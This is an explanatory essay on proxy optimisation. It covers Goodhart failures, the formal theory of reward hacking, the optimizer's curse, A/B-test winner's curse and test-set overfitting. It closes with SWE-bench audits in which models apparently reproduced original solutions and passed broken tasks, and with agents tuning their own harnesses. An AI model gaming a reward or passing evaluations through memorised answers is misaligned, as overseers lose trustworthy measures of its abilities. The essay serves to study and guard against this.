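Neth therefore proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance holds if every state with the highest attainable V has at least one uncounted feature above its floor. Maximising the proxy puts all the uncounted features at their floors, so under this condition it can't produce the best result, and the ideal loss is positive. To apply the condition, we can ask whether the best attainable outcome would devote any resources to what the proxy leaves out. For a university department that counts publications, this means asking whether its best possible year would involve any effort to make the papers significant. However, Minimal Balance doesn't determine whether optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing. It holds in the example from both starting points.

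Actual Balance compares maximising the proxy with doing nothing. It holds if some uncounted feature is above its floor today, and every attainable state with that feature at its floor is worse than today. Maximising the proxy must then make things worse than today. If today's state is (3, 3), the condition holds, because the best attainable state with y at zero has a V of 4.25, below today's 6. It fails from (2, 2), where today's V is only 4.

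To check Actual Balance, a practitioner can imagine each important thing the proxy omits, in turn, at its worst possible level, with everything else as good as the resources allow. If any of these imagined states would be worse than the present, nobody should maximise the proxy without limit. This is much easier than checking Compactness because it doesn't require numbers for V, only a judgement about which states are better than today's.

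Actual Balance may be too easy to satisfy, though. If an English hospital had optimised only waiting times, it could have discharged every patient at the door. Treatment would have been as bad as possible and patients far worse off than before the target, so something like Actual Balance seems to hold. Yet the target appears to have saved lives, presumably because doctors kept treating people and no hospital pushed the proxy near its extreme. Actual Balance probably holds for most proxies of complicated goals, including the useful ones. That is a good reason to limit optimisation, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two proxies that we would optimise only moderately.

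### Features that support each other

The model assumes that lowering an uncounted feature always frees resources for a counted one. Several features can improve together while there are spare resources, but once these run out, improving one feature means lowering another. Under this assumption, it is unsurprising that the uncounted features end up at their floors. But the assumption is often false. If a hospital let its hygiene slip, it would have more infections, longer stays and fewer free beds, so emergency patients would wait longer. A manager who cared only about waiting times would therefore still have a reason to keep the wards clean.

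Suppose we change Neth's example slightly. V is still x + y, but the most x we can have is 4 − (y − 2)², so too little y makes x harder to achieve. The proxy x reaches its maximum of 4 at y = 2, well above the floor, and V is 6. The highest attainable V is 6.25, at y = 2.5. Leaving y out of the proxy therefore lowers V by only 0.25, compared with 2.40 in the original example.

So a useful question about each thing the proxy leaves out is whether neglecting it would make the proxy easier or harder to raise. If neglect makes the proxy harder to raise, the optimiser has a reason to look after that feature too. This protection usually has limits. Clean wards shorten stays, but beyond some point more cleaning only uses up staff time. If Wentworth is right about established organisations, trade-offs will also be common in practice. But whether a particular proxy involves a trade-off is an empirical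 question, and the model assumes an answer.

### Where optimisation ends and how it begins

The results so far describe where optimisation ends. Neth stresses that they don't show how soon the damage starts without further assumptions about the path optimisation takes. V might rise for years before it falls, or start falling immediately.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's one result about early steps is that, near the starting point, every increase in the proxy U is also an increase in the true goal V if two conditions hold. First, U must count the features where a further increase currently adds the most value for the resources it uses, and must give them the same value as V. Second, the optimiser must lower an uncounted feature only as far as is needed to raise a counted one.

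In Neth's example, the states x = 2, y = 4 and x = 4, y = 2 both use up the whole resource limit, and V is 6 in both. In the first state, giving up a tiny amount of y makes room for about four times as much extra x, so optimising x raises V until x and y are equal. In the second, a tiny increase in x requires giving up about four times as much y, so optimising x lowers V from the first step. A proxy is therefore a better guide when it measures something that people have neglected relative to its value and the resources it uses. The proxy becomes a worse guide as that neglect ends, which is why Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider replacing it during optimisation.

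The assumption about waste is necessary. Without it, the optimiser might destroy a huge amount of an uncounted feature for a trivial gain in the proxy, and only stopping it immediately would guarantee no loss.

### Proxies that can never mislead

We might hope for a proxy that is safe at every step, whatever route the optimiser takes. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigated whether such proxies exist. They call a proxy and a true goal hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

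$$U(\pi)>U(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad V(\pi)<V(\pi').$$

Switching from π′ to π would then increase the proxy U but reduce the true goal V. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable, and increasing U within that set never reduces V.

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that gives one point each for the attic and the bedroom and none for the kitchen is unhackable over the eight possible choices of rooms. The robot may neglect the kitchen, but no choice has a higher proxy score and a lower true value than another. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1, while cleaning the other two rooms scores 0 but is worth twice as much.

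A proxy can also fail by weighting things too crudely. A proxy that gives one point per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the attic and bedroom together earn more points than the kitchen but are worth only 2.5. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rough intuition, that omissions are acceptable if together they matter less than any single thing the proxy includes.

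The safe proxies in these examples depend on the robot having only eight options. Suppose it can also act at random. One policy cleans the attic with a probability of 10% and does nothing else, so its expected score is 0.1 on both the proxy and the true goal. Another always cleans the kitchen, which scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true goal. The proxy that counted the attic and the bedroom, which was unhackable over the eight choices, now ranks the first policy above the second, even though the second is better.

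Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true goal V does, or if one of the two is constant. A constant proxy gives the optimiser no way to choose between policies, and a proxy with the same ranking as V is as good as V itself, so no useful simplification of the goal is unhackable.

The proof is easiest to follow if a policy may toss a coin at the start and then stick to the outcome. If neither measure is constant and the pair is unhackable, some policy must be best on both U and V, and some policy must be worst on both. If we follow the best policy with probability p and the worst otherwise, both U and V rise steadily with p. Suppose another policy matches the 70% mix on U but only the 50% mix on V. It then has a higher U and a lower V than the 60% mix, so the pair is hackable after all. To avoid this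 contradiction, every policy must match the same mix on both measures, which means U and V rank all policies identically.

Policies that choose each action based only on the current situation can't remember a coin toss, so they need a different proof, but the result is the same. The result also holds for any set of policies that contains every small variation on some policy. The set of all policies that come close to the maximum is one example, so considering only good policies doesn't help. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from a more general one, which also covers optimising the right goal in an inaccurate simulation of the world.

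The definition is extremely strict, so this is less alarming than it sounds. The robot that maximises the proxy still cleans the attic and the bedroom, so it achieves at least two thirds of the possible value. The proxy's mistake about the 10% policy never affects the result. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict", partly because it gives equal weight to valuable behaviour that scores badly on the proxy, which an optimiser may never come across. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to solve climate change in the process. They also note that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the requirement "clearly too restrictive". Since nearly every proxy is hackable over all policies, we learn very little about a particular proxy from knowing that it is hackable.

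### Why fewer options help

With a finite set of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that every true goal has a proxy that is unhackable, isn't constant and doesn't simply reproduce the ranking by V. To find one, they start with V and gradually change how much each action is worth, moving towards a measure that would reverse the order of two policies. They stop when a pair first ties, which must happen before it can swap places. The resulting proxy treats some policies as equal when they aren't, but it never ranks a worse one above a better one.

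*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small correction. If we represent each policy as a point given by how often it takes each action in each situation, the theorem fails when all the points lie on a single line. Along a line, a measure can only rise steadily, fall steadily or stay constant, so two measures must agree completely or disagree completely unless at least one is constant.

The theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the one we have may not qualify. Checking it properly would mean ranking every option by V, which would make the proxy unnecessary. A more practical approach is to remove options, which can make a mediocre proxy good enough. Suppose the options in Neth's example are (2, 2), (3, 3) and (3.5, 3). The proxy x ranks them correctly and picks the last, where V is 6.5. If we add (4.2, 0.5), the proxy picks that instead, and V is only 4.7. To prevent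 this, somebody only has to notice that the new option has almost no beauty and remove it.

A minimum standard for an uncounted feature works in a similar way. If the optimiser must keep y at 2 or above, V at the proxy's maximum rises from 4.25 to 6. If the minimum is 3, V is 6.58. The proxy still ranks some of the allowed states wrongly. For example, it puts (3, 2) above (2.5, 3.5), although their true values are 5 and 6. So the proxy remains hackable in the strict sense, but the allowed state it ranks highest is now a good one.

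The strictest rule forbids any change to the uncounted features. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that under this rule, if the proxy U values the counted features as the true goal V does, any gain in U is an equal gain in V, however strong the optimisation. Neth objects that it is hard to hold constant what we can't measure. A minimum standard is less demanding because someone only has to notice when things have become unacceptable, but it protects only the features that someone thought to include.

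A claim about very few policies may also be enough. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its corrected proxy is unhackable over a set of just two policies, the reference policy and the one that maximises the corrected proxy. That comparison is the one that matters to someone deciding whether to replace the old behaviour with the new, though the result doesn't cover the policies in between.

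Capable optimisers make all of this harder, because they can find options that nobody thought to remove. In the theoretical model in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless its designers specify the proxy in astronomical detail. But if the set of policies is finite and the agent's capabilities are limited enough, some proxy improves on the status quo, however little detail the designers can provide.

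## Selection bias: why the top score overstates

Limiting the options also helps with regressional failure, which affects even good proxies. When scores contain random error, the top score tends to overstate its option's true value. The expected overstatement is called the selection bias.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe an executive whose analysts recommend an investment with a large positive expected value. The analysis seems fair, but she is still a bit sceptical. Smith and Winkler show that she is right to be, even if all the analysts' estimates are unbiased.

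### How unbiased scores become biased

Let option i have the true value Vᵢ and the score Uᵢ = Vᵢ + Xᵢ, where the error Xᵢ averages zero for every option. Each score is then unbiased, because repeated measurements of the same option would average out at its true value. Call the option that is really best b, and the option with the highest score w. Then

$$E[U_w]\;\ge\;E[U_b]\;=\;V_b\;\ge\;E[V_w].$$

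The first step holds because w has the highest score, so it scores at least as high as b. The equality holds because which option is b doesn't depend on the scores, so b's error still averages zero. The last step holds because no option is worth more than b. So the winner's score is, on average, at least as high as its true value, and strictly higher if any other option has a chance of outscoring b. The errors don't have to be independent, equally large or normally distributed.

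In Smith and Winkler's simplest case, three options are all worth exactly zero, and their scores have independent errors drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest score is below zero only if all three errors are negative, which happens one time in eight. The gap between any two scores averages 2/√π, or about 1.13. The three gaps between pairs add up to twice the distance from the lowest score to the highest, so that distance averages about 1.69. The scores are symmetric around zero, so the highest averages half of this, or about 0.85. Since the chosen option is worth zero, anyone who believes its score will be disappointed by that amount on average.

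The bias grows slowly with the number of options. When the errors are standard normal, it is 1.54 for ten equally good options, 2.04 for thirty, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand, and it cannot exceed √(2 log n) for any n options.

Luck matters less when the options differ in true value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with equally spaced true values, again with standard normal errors.

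| Gap between neighbouring options | Expected overstatement | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Because of a mistake in the simulation, the original 2006 paper gave much lower figures for the overstatement, such as 0.22 instead of 0.54 for a gap of 1. Readers who rely on that version will think the problem disappears sooner than it does.

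### When the top score picks the wrong option

Despite this bias, the optimiser may be choosing well and only expecting too much, as the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) stresses in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse*. He considers a series of decisions in which someone picks the better-looking option each time. Each choice may be the best one available on the evidence, but the sum of the estimates for the chosen options will overstate their total value, so a manager who budgets on that sum will run short.

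To see when the choice itself goes wrong, we need an estimate of V that allows for noise. Suppose that before seeing any scores we believe the options' true values follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ². This belief is called the prior. If the score then adds normal noise with variance σ², our best estimate of the true value is

$$E[V\mid U]=m+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,(U-m).$$

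The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between options. If it is 0.8, we keep 80% of the distance between the score and the mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls every score towards the mean, and pulls noisier scores further.

Shrinkage also removes the selection bias, provided the prior is right. An unbiased score is correct on average across repeated measurements of an option with a given true value, whereas a shrunken score is correct on average across all the options with a given score. We need the second property when we choose, because we know the scores and not the true values. Picking the highest score uses only the scores, so it introduces no new bias.

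If all the options have the same prior and equally noisy scores, shrinkage multiplies every distance from the mean by the same fraction. This preserves the ranking, so the option with the top score still has the highest expected true value. Selecting harder raises that expected value further. The results below assume a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for both the prior and the noise.

| Number of options | Average top score | Average true value of that option |
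|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.20 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 30 | 2.89 | 1.44 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |

The overstatement grows from 0.60 to 2.29, but so does the true value. This agrees with Wentworth's point that noise of roughly constant size doesn't by itself make a proxy harmful. (Errors with heavier tails than the normal distribution can behave quite differently.)

When some scores are noisier than others, the ranking can reverse. Suppose that the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. Option A scores 3 with a noise variance of 4, and option B scores 1.5 with a noise variance of 0.25. Then

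$$\text{A: }\frac{1}{1+4}\times 3=0.6,\qquad \text{B: }\frac{1}{1+0.25}\times 1.5=1.2.$$

A has twice B's score but half its expected value. The formula for the remaining uncertainty gives B about a 73% chance of being the better option. A would have needed a score of 6 to match B's expected value.

A reader's comment under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a summary of Smith and Winkler's paper, illustrates this bias with ten boxes of gold coins. One box held 50 coins and was labelled correctly. The commenter labelled each of the other nine by adding the difference between two rolls of a large die to the true number of coins. The highest of these labels was 60, but each of the nine boxes held 45 coins. Someone who trusted the labels would have taken 45 coins instead of 50.

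Unequal noise is common because one option is usually to carry on as before, and we tend to know much more about that option than the others. Suppose we know the status quo is worth exactly 0, and thirty new options are all worth −0.5. If their scores have standard normal noise, the best of the thirty will score about 1.5 on average. Anyone who compares that score with 0 will almost always switch to something worse. So noise alone can make a proxy fail even the lenient standard of safety if most of the new options are worse than the status quo and nobody corrects the winning score.

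### Inflated results from A/B tests

Companies that run A/B tests usually call this effect the winner's curse, after a similar problem in competitive bidding. If several firms bid for a contract, the lowest bidder has probably underestimated the cost.

A company typically launches every change whose measured effect passes some threshold, and not only the single best. Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, a paper from Amazon, derives the resulting bias. If a change has the true effect V, the measurement has standard error σ and the threshold is k, the measured effect overstates the true one, among tests that pass, by an average of

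$$\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z)}{1-\Phi(z)},\qquad z=\frac{k-V}{\sigma},$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is the probability of a value below z. Let σ be 1 and k be 1.96, the usual threshold for statistical significance. A change with a true effect of 0.5 will then show an average effect of 2.4 whenever it passes, nearly five times too much. A change with a true effect of 3 will show 3.27, which is only 9% too much. The bias is therefore worst when the experiment is too small for the effect it is trying to detect.

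The inflation is difficult to measure in real experiments because nobody knows the true effects. To estimate it, Deng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing*, used 1,026 experiments run by a single product team. They randomly split the users in each experiment into two halves and treated the second half as a repeat of the first. They kept the 168 experiments in which the first half showed an effect with a p-value below 0.1, a fairly lenient test of significance. The second halves played no part in this selection, so their results were unbiased, and they were typically closer to zero than the first-half results. The inflation was greater in experiments with fewer than 20 million users. Very large effects needed relatively little correction.

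Kessler estimated how much this bias inflates a company's total measured gains, using Amazon's tests from 2023. He added up the measured effects of the changes that met a standard launch rule, and found that shrinkage reduced the total by nearly 60%. Two product groups each appeared to have contributed about 7% of the unadjusted total, but after shrinkage one had contributed about twice as much as the other. These results come from a statistical model rather than repeated tests, so their accuracy depends on the model's prior.

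*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) uses 167 experiments at Meta in which the company later tested exactly the same change on a new sample. The original estimates missed the later results by about 0.13 percentage points on average. Ordinary shrinkage reduced this error by 12%, and a more flexible version reduced it by 21%. These reductions are not directly comparable with Amazon's 60%, because they measure error against later results that were themselves noisy. Even a perfect estimate of the true effect would have missed those results by some amount.

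### What the remedies cost

The most reliable remedy is to run the winning experiment again on new users and use only the new result. That result is unbiased if the team reports it whatever it shows. But repeating every winner takes a lot of time and users, and Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication "prohibitively expensive". It may still be practical for the few decisions that matter most.

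Replication has a more serious limitation for a proxy, because it corrects only errors that change from one measurement to the next, and many of a proxy's errors don't. For example, a reward model that overrates flattering answers will overrate the same answer every time it scores it. Suppose that in Smith and Winkler's case of three equally good options, half of the error variance is noise that a new measurement would replace and half is a fixed fault in the proxy. The winning score overstates the true value by 0.85 on average, and a second score from the same proxy would still overstate it by 0.42. Removing the rest requires assessing V by a method that doesn't share the fault, such as expert review.

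A team can instead split its sample, using half of the users to pick the winner and the other half to estimate its effect. This gives an unbiased estimate without extra users, but makes both steps less precise. In Smith and Winkler's example with a gap of 1 between the options, halving the sample doubles the noise variance, which has the same effect as narrowing the gap to about 0.7. The chance of picking the best option then falls from 73% to roughly 63%. Mudd and colleagues also point out that a company that needs larger experiments to make up for this can run fewer of them.

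Shrinkage needs no new data on the winner and allows the full sample to be used for choosing it. But it requires a prior, which companies estimate from past experiments. Deng and colleagues estimate that this typically takes at least 50 to 100 experiments, and report that experimenters sometimes doubt whether the past ones represent the new feature they are testing.

Shrinkage can also be too strong. Mudd and colleagues found that a uniform formula pulled the real winners at Meta too far towards the average, because a few changes had much larger effects than a normal distribution would suggest. Their alternative sets m to 0 and replaces τ² with (U² + τ²)/4, which shrinks large effects less. If m is 0 and τ² and σ² are both 1, the uniform formula reduces a measured effect of 10 to 5, while theirs reduces it only to 9.6. For a measured effect of 1, the uniform formula gives 0.5 and theirs gives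 0.33. Their formula makes sense for averages over many users, where an enormous effect is unlikely to be an accident, but it would be a poor rule for a proxy that can have enormous errors.

Shrinkage can also fail to correct for selection if the prior doesn't describe how the results came about. Mudd and colleagues distinguish a company that tests many different changes from one that tests the same change repeatedly. Ordinary shrinkage is enough for the first company. If the second company estimates the effect using only the tests that passed, it also needs to correct for the missing tests.

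### Does anybody know the prior?

A company with a thousand past experiments can estimate the prior from them. But many important choices have no such record, and critics object that the correction then rests on made-up numbers. This dispute has been prominent in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and often compares charities by rough cost-effectiveness estimates.

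Chris Smith wrote *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) after two and a half years as an analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell. He argues that the curse should worry people greatly when they choose between projects with large, poorly understood uncertainties. He also thinks the proposed Bayesian corrections are often unrealistic, because any particular prior is very hard to defend in many situations. More generally, he considers it a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

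Chris Smith's example is mass treatment for intestinal worms in places where nearly all infections are light and cause few obvious symptoms. The case for treatment there is extrapolated from a study in a very different setting, where infections were much heavier. GiveWell applied many discounts and probabilities to adjust for the differences, but Smith doubts that anyone can do this reliably, however careful they are. He would trust projects more if they look good under several different models, and would try to learn more before relying on an uncertain estimate.

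One critic replied in the comments that we can specify a prior, and that any prior is as hard to attack as it is to defend. He added that only the order of the projects matters, so the curse is a problem only when we compare well-understood projects with poorly understood ones. Chris Smith answered that poorly understood projects also differ in how uncertain they are, and that we don't fully know those differences. This seems right, and it is a difficulty because the ranking of A and B above depends on knowing that their noise variances are 4 and 0.25.

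The critic's other, stronger reply is that every method of choosing has its own selection bias. If we pick the project that looks good under the most models, we will tend to pick one that looks good under more models than it should. Giving up explicit probabilities therefore doesn't avoid the bias, and it makes the bias harder to estimate.

Ranking projects by their unadjusted scores still implies a prior. As τ² grows, the shrinkage formula adjusts the scores less and less, so leaving them unadjusted amounts to assuming that the projects' true values are spread over an almost unlimited range. For charities or product changes, that is usually much harder to believe than a rough guess at the prior.

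A rough guess at the prior may also be enough, because the decision often depends only on which side of one or two thresholds the prior falls. With the prior mean at 0, option B remains ahead of option A unless τ² is above 3.5, which means a standard deviation of about 1.9. If we keep τ² at 1 and change the mean, B remains ahead unless the typical option is worth more than 1. So we can choose B without agreeing on an exact prior, as long as we agree that typical options are worth little and rarely differ by several points. In Kessler's simulations, shrinkage with the wrong prior still reduced the bias in every case except those in which the company underestimated the standard deviation of the true effects by more than a factor of two.

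Deng and colleagues offer a method for teams with too few past experiments to estimate a whole prior. The team only has to guess the share of changes that do nothing, p₀. If a test has a p-value of p, below about 0.37, the odds that the change does nothing are at least

$$\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\times\bigl(-e\,p\log p\bigr),$$

assuming that small effects are more common than large ones. Suppose that 80% of changes do nothing and a test gives p = 0.05. The odds are then at least 4 × 0.41 = 1.63, so there is at most a 38% chance that the change has any effect, and the team should cut its measured effect by at least 62%. The 80% is not an extravagant guess. In Deng and colleagues' experience with mature products, 70% to 80% of tests may show no movement in a measure such as revenue.

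If reasonable people still disagree about which side of the threshold they are on, measuring the noisy option, A, again is probably better than arguing further about the prior. Suppose new measurements of A, with independent errors, keep giving a score of 3. A's shrunken score is 1.0 after two measurements in total, still below B's 1.2, but after three it is 1.29 and A becomes the better choice.

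## Overfitting to a reused test

Machine-learning researchers often score every candidate on the same fixed set of test items. Repeating the test doesn't reduce the noise that comes from the choice of items, because the items are the same each time. A search that uses the test repeatedly can find candidates that fit the quirks of those items but do no better on anything else. This overfitting can be much worse than the selection bias of a single round, because each score can influence what the search tries next.

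### A thousand coin-flippers

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no items, and 1,000 classifiers (programs that sort items into categories) answer each item by tossing a fair coin. U is a classifier's score on the test, and V is the share of new items it would get right, which is 50% for all of them. The scores vary by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.25/1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best classifier will score about 55% on the test but still get 50% of new items right.

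Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, a paper on machine-learning competitions, give the standard bound for classifiers that somebody fixes before seeing any scores. With k classifiers and n items, the probability that any score misses the true accuracy by more than ε is at most

$$2k\,e^{-2\varepsilon^2 n}.$$

With k = 1,000 classifiers and n = 1,000 test examples, all the scores are within 7.3 points of their true values with a probability of at least 95%. With a million classifiers, the margin is 9.4 points. The margin grows like √(log k / n), so testing many more classifiers widens it only slightly.

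The bound no longer applies once the scores influence later submissions. Blum and Hardt describe a simple way to exploit this. Someone submits k random answer sheets and keeps those that get at least half of the items right. They then submit a final sheet with the kept sheets' most common answer to each item. When n is 1,000, the kept sheets are on average about 1.3 percentage points better than chance on these particular items. Taking the most common answer combines these small advantages, while the rest of the sheets' answers largely cancel out.

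| Random sheets | Average best single score | Average score of the vote | Accuracy on new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 57% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 56% | 96% | 50% |

Until the score gets close to 100%, the vote's overstatement grows like √(k/n). The vote is only one more submission, but we used the scores to choose it from 2ᵏ possible votes, one for each choice of which sheets to keep. Replacing k with 2ᵏ in √(log k / n) gives √(k/n), apart from a constant. To know how inflated a score can be, we therefore have to count every candidate the search could have reached, including those it never tried.

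An analyst can make a similar mistake by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) cites a simulation known as Freedman's paradox. The analyst selects the variables that are significantly related to an outcome, then fits a model to them using the same data. Relationships in the model then appear significant even if none of the variables is related to the outcome.

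### Ways to protect a test

The simplest protection, as with A/B tests, is to set some data aside and use it only once, to score the final choice. A single score on 1,000 items has a margin of error of about three points, however long the search was. But if the team dislikes the result and resumes the search, that margin is no longer guaranteed for its next score on the same items.

Early stopping limits overfitting during training. The team scores the model on a separate validation set after each round, stops when that score no longer improves, and keeps the best version. Choosing the best version also reuses the validation set, so the team still needs other data for the final score.

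Dwork and colleagues designed a procedure called Thresholdout for analysts who need to consult the held-out data many times. The analyst can see the training data but has to send questions about the held-out data to a program. For each question, such as "how accurate is this classifier?", the program works as follows:

1. It calculates the answer on both the training data and the held-out data.
2. If the two answers differ by less than a threshold, such as one point plus some random noise, it returns the training answer.
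3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out answer with noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

If a classifier gets 80% on the training data and 79.5% on the held-out data, the program will usually return 80%, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out items. If another classifier gets 90% and 78%, the program returns 78% with a little noise added, and the analyst learns that the classifier has overfitted. The noise makes it hard to work out the answers to individual items.

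In theory, the number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the held-out set, provided that few of them use any of the budget. But the published guarantee requires about 69 million held-out items to answer 1,000 questions with a budget of ten and have every answer within five points of the truth with 95% probability. Dwork and colleagues chose simple constants for the theorem over the tightest ones, so it is more useful for estimating how the required sample size grows than for choosing one.

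Blum and Hardt's own method, the Ladder, does less and needs less data. The leaderboard shows a new score only if a submission beats the participant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Someone who submits random sheets learns little, because records become rare. Even with no margin, only seven or eight of 1,000 random sheets would be expected to set a record, so the vote would have that many useful sheets instead of about 500. The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and no method can do better than order √(log k / n).

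In a version without a preset margin, a submission must beat the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between them. Blum and Hardt tried this on 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality competition on the contest website Kaggle. This rule changed the top ten only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant. But the Ladder is vulnerable to participants who open extra accounts. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of test items sufficient for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

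### Reuse did less damage than expected

Most researchers used none of these special procedures. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) calls it common practice to adjust a model's settings using the test set. Two studies from 2019 found little sign that years of this had inflated scores on popular tests, although in theory it should have.

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues) examined 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle splits each test set into a public part, which provides scores during the competition, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. Participants can overfit to the public part, and the gap between their public and private scores indicates how much they did.

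In the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, public and private scores matched closely in all but one, where the organisers hadn't split the data at random. The largest competition had 35,247 submissions and 249,344 public test items. That many submissions of coin-flip guesses could have been combined into a vote that scored about 58%, so overfitting could have been visible, but the real scores showed hardly any. In some competitions, the top tenth of submissions showed mild overfitting, typically less than one point. Most of the exceptions had very small test sets, including one with 90 public items and another with recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum.

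In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled images that researchers had used heavily for almost a decade. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3 to 15 percentage points lower for CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points lower for ImageNet, which looks like severe overfitting.

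But the later models lost less on the new test, even though they had had more opportunity to adapt to the old one. If adaptation had caused the drop in scores, they should have lost more. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, while one of the oldest methods fell from 85.6% to 73.1%. Each extra point on the original test corresponded to about 1.7 extra points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and 1.1 for ImageNet, and the rankings barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably slightly harder, and could reproduce the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by using only the easiest new images. So the old scores were a good basis for choosing a model, even though they overstated how well it would do on slightly different images.

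Blum and Hardt had already suggested one reason why reuse might do so little harm. Researchers who only check whether their latest model clearly beats the previous best are roughly following the Ladder without knowing it. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) discusses other reasons. For example, a test with many possible answers per item is harder to exploit. A model that an expert could describe in a few words is also unlikely to have overfitted much, because the number of short descriptions is limited, the same counting argument as for the coin-flippers.

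### The SWE-bench audits

These studies covered classifiers that people had tuned by hand and that hadn't trained on the test answers. It isn't safe to assume either condition for language models in 2026. SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming problems in METR's study of rejected code changes, comes from public software projects, and AI companies also train their models on such projects.

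In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that the best score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for.

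OpenAI also tested three models from different companies, and each could reproduce parts of the original solutions or the exact wording of some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Its reasoning on one of them included a parameter that the tests required but the instructions left out, along with the software version that introduced it.

The faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved everything else would score about 84%, not far above the best score at the time. Near that level, further gains in the score may depend more on having seen the answers than on programming better. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro.

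OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the 731 public SWE-bench Pro tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Reviewers assisted by AI agents then judged 200 of the tasks to be broken, and a separate group of engineers put the figure at 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

The best model must have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks, because its score was above 72.6%, the most it could have earned from the other 531 tasks alone. Only about 30 of the 200 had tests too weak to catch an incomplete solution, so the model must also have passed some tasks with overly strict tests, missing requirements or misleading instructions. It may have guessed well or seen the original code, but the audit doesn't show which.

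Limiting how often people see the scores would have prevented neither problem. The Ladder and Thresholdout both assume that the candidates have learned nothing about the test items except through the scores, and that correct answers are marked correct. Before relying on a held-out test, someone has to check that its answers are absent from the training data, and read a sample of the failures and passes.

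### Agents that tune themselves

AI systems now do much of this kind of search. They often adjust a harness, the set of instructions, tools and control rules around a language model that works as an agent. An automated search can try many more versions than a person would, often scoring them on a test with fewer than a hundred tasks.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (2026) split Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, into 45 tasks for tuning, 10 for choosing the best version and 34 for the final score. Tuning raised the final score by 1.2 points with Claude Opus 4.6, left it unchanged with GPT-5.4 and lowered it by 1.4 points with GPT-5.4 mini. The same method had produced gains when scored on the tasks used for tuning. Thirty-four tasks are too few to rule out a small real improvement, but the contrast points to severe overfitting. *Do Agent Optimizers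 Compound?* (2026) similarly found that GEPA, a method that rewrites prompts after reviewing earlier attempts, did well on the first set of tasks but had weak or negative effects on new ones.

In other studies, the gains from tuning carried over at least partly to new tasks. *AutoSaddler* (2026) tuned a harness on one simulated environment, and the tuned harness scored 5.9 points higher than the original on another. *MemoHarness* (2026) tested its tuned harnesses on six unfamiliar sets of tasks and found "positive but selective transfer", which was strongest when the tuning had used long tasks that required tools.

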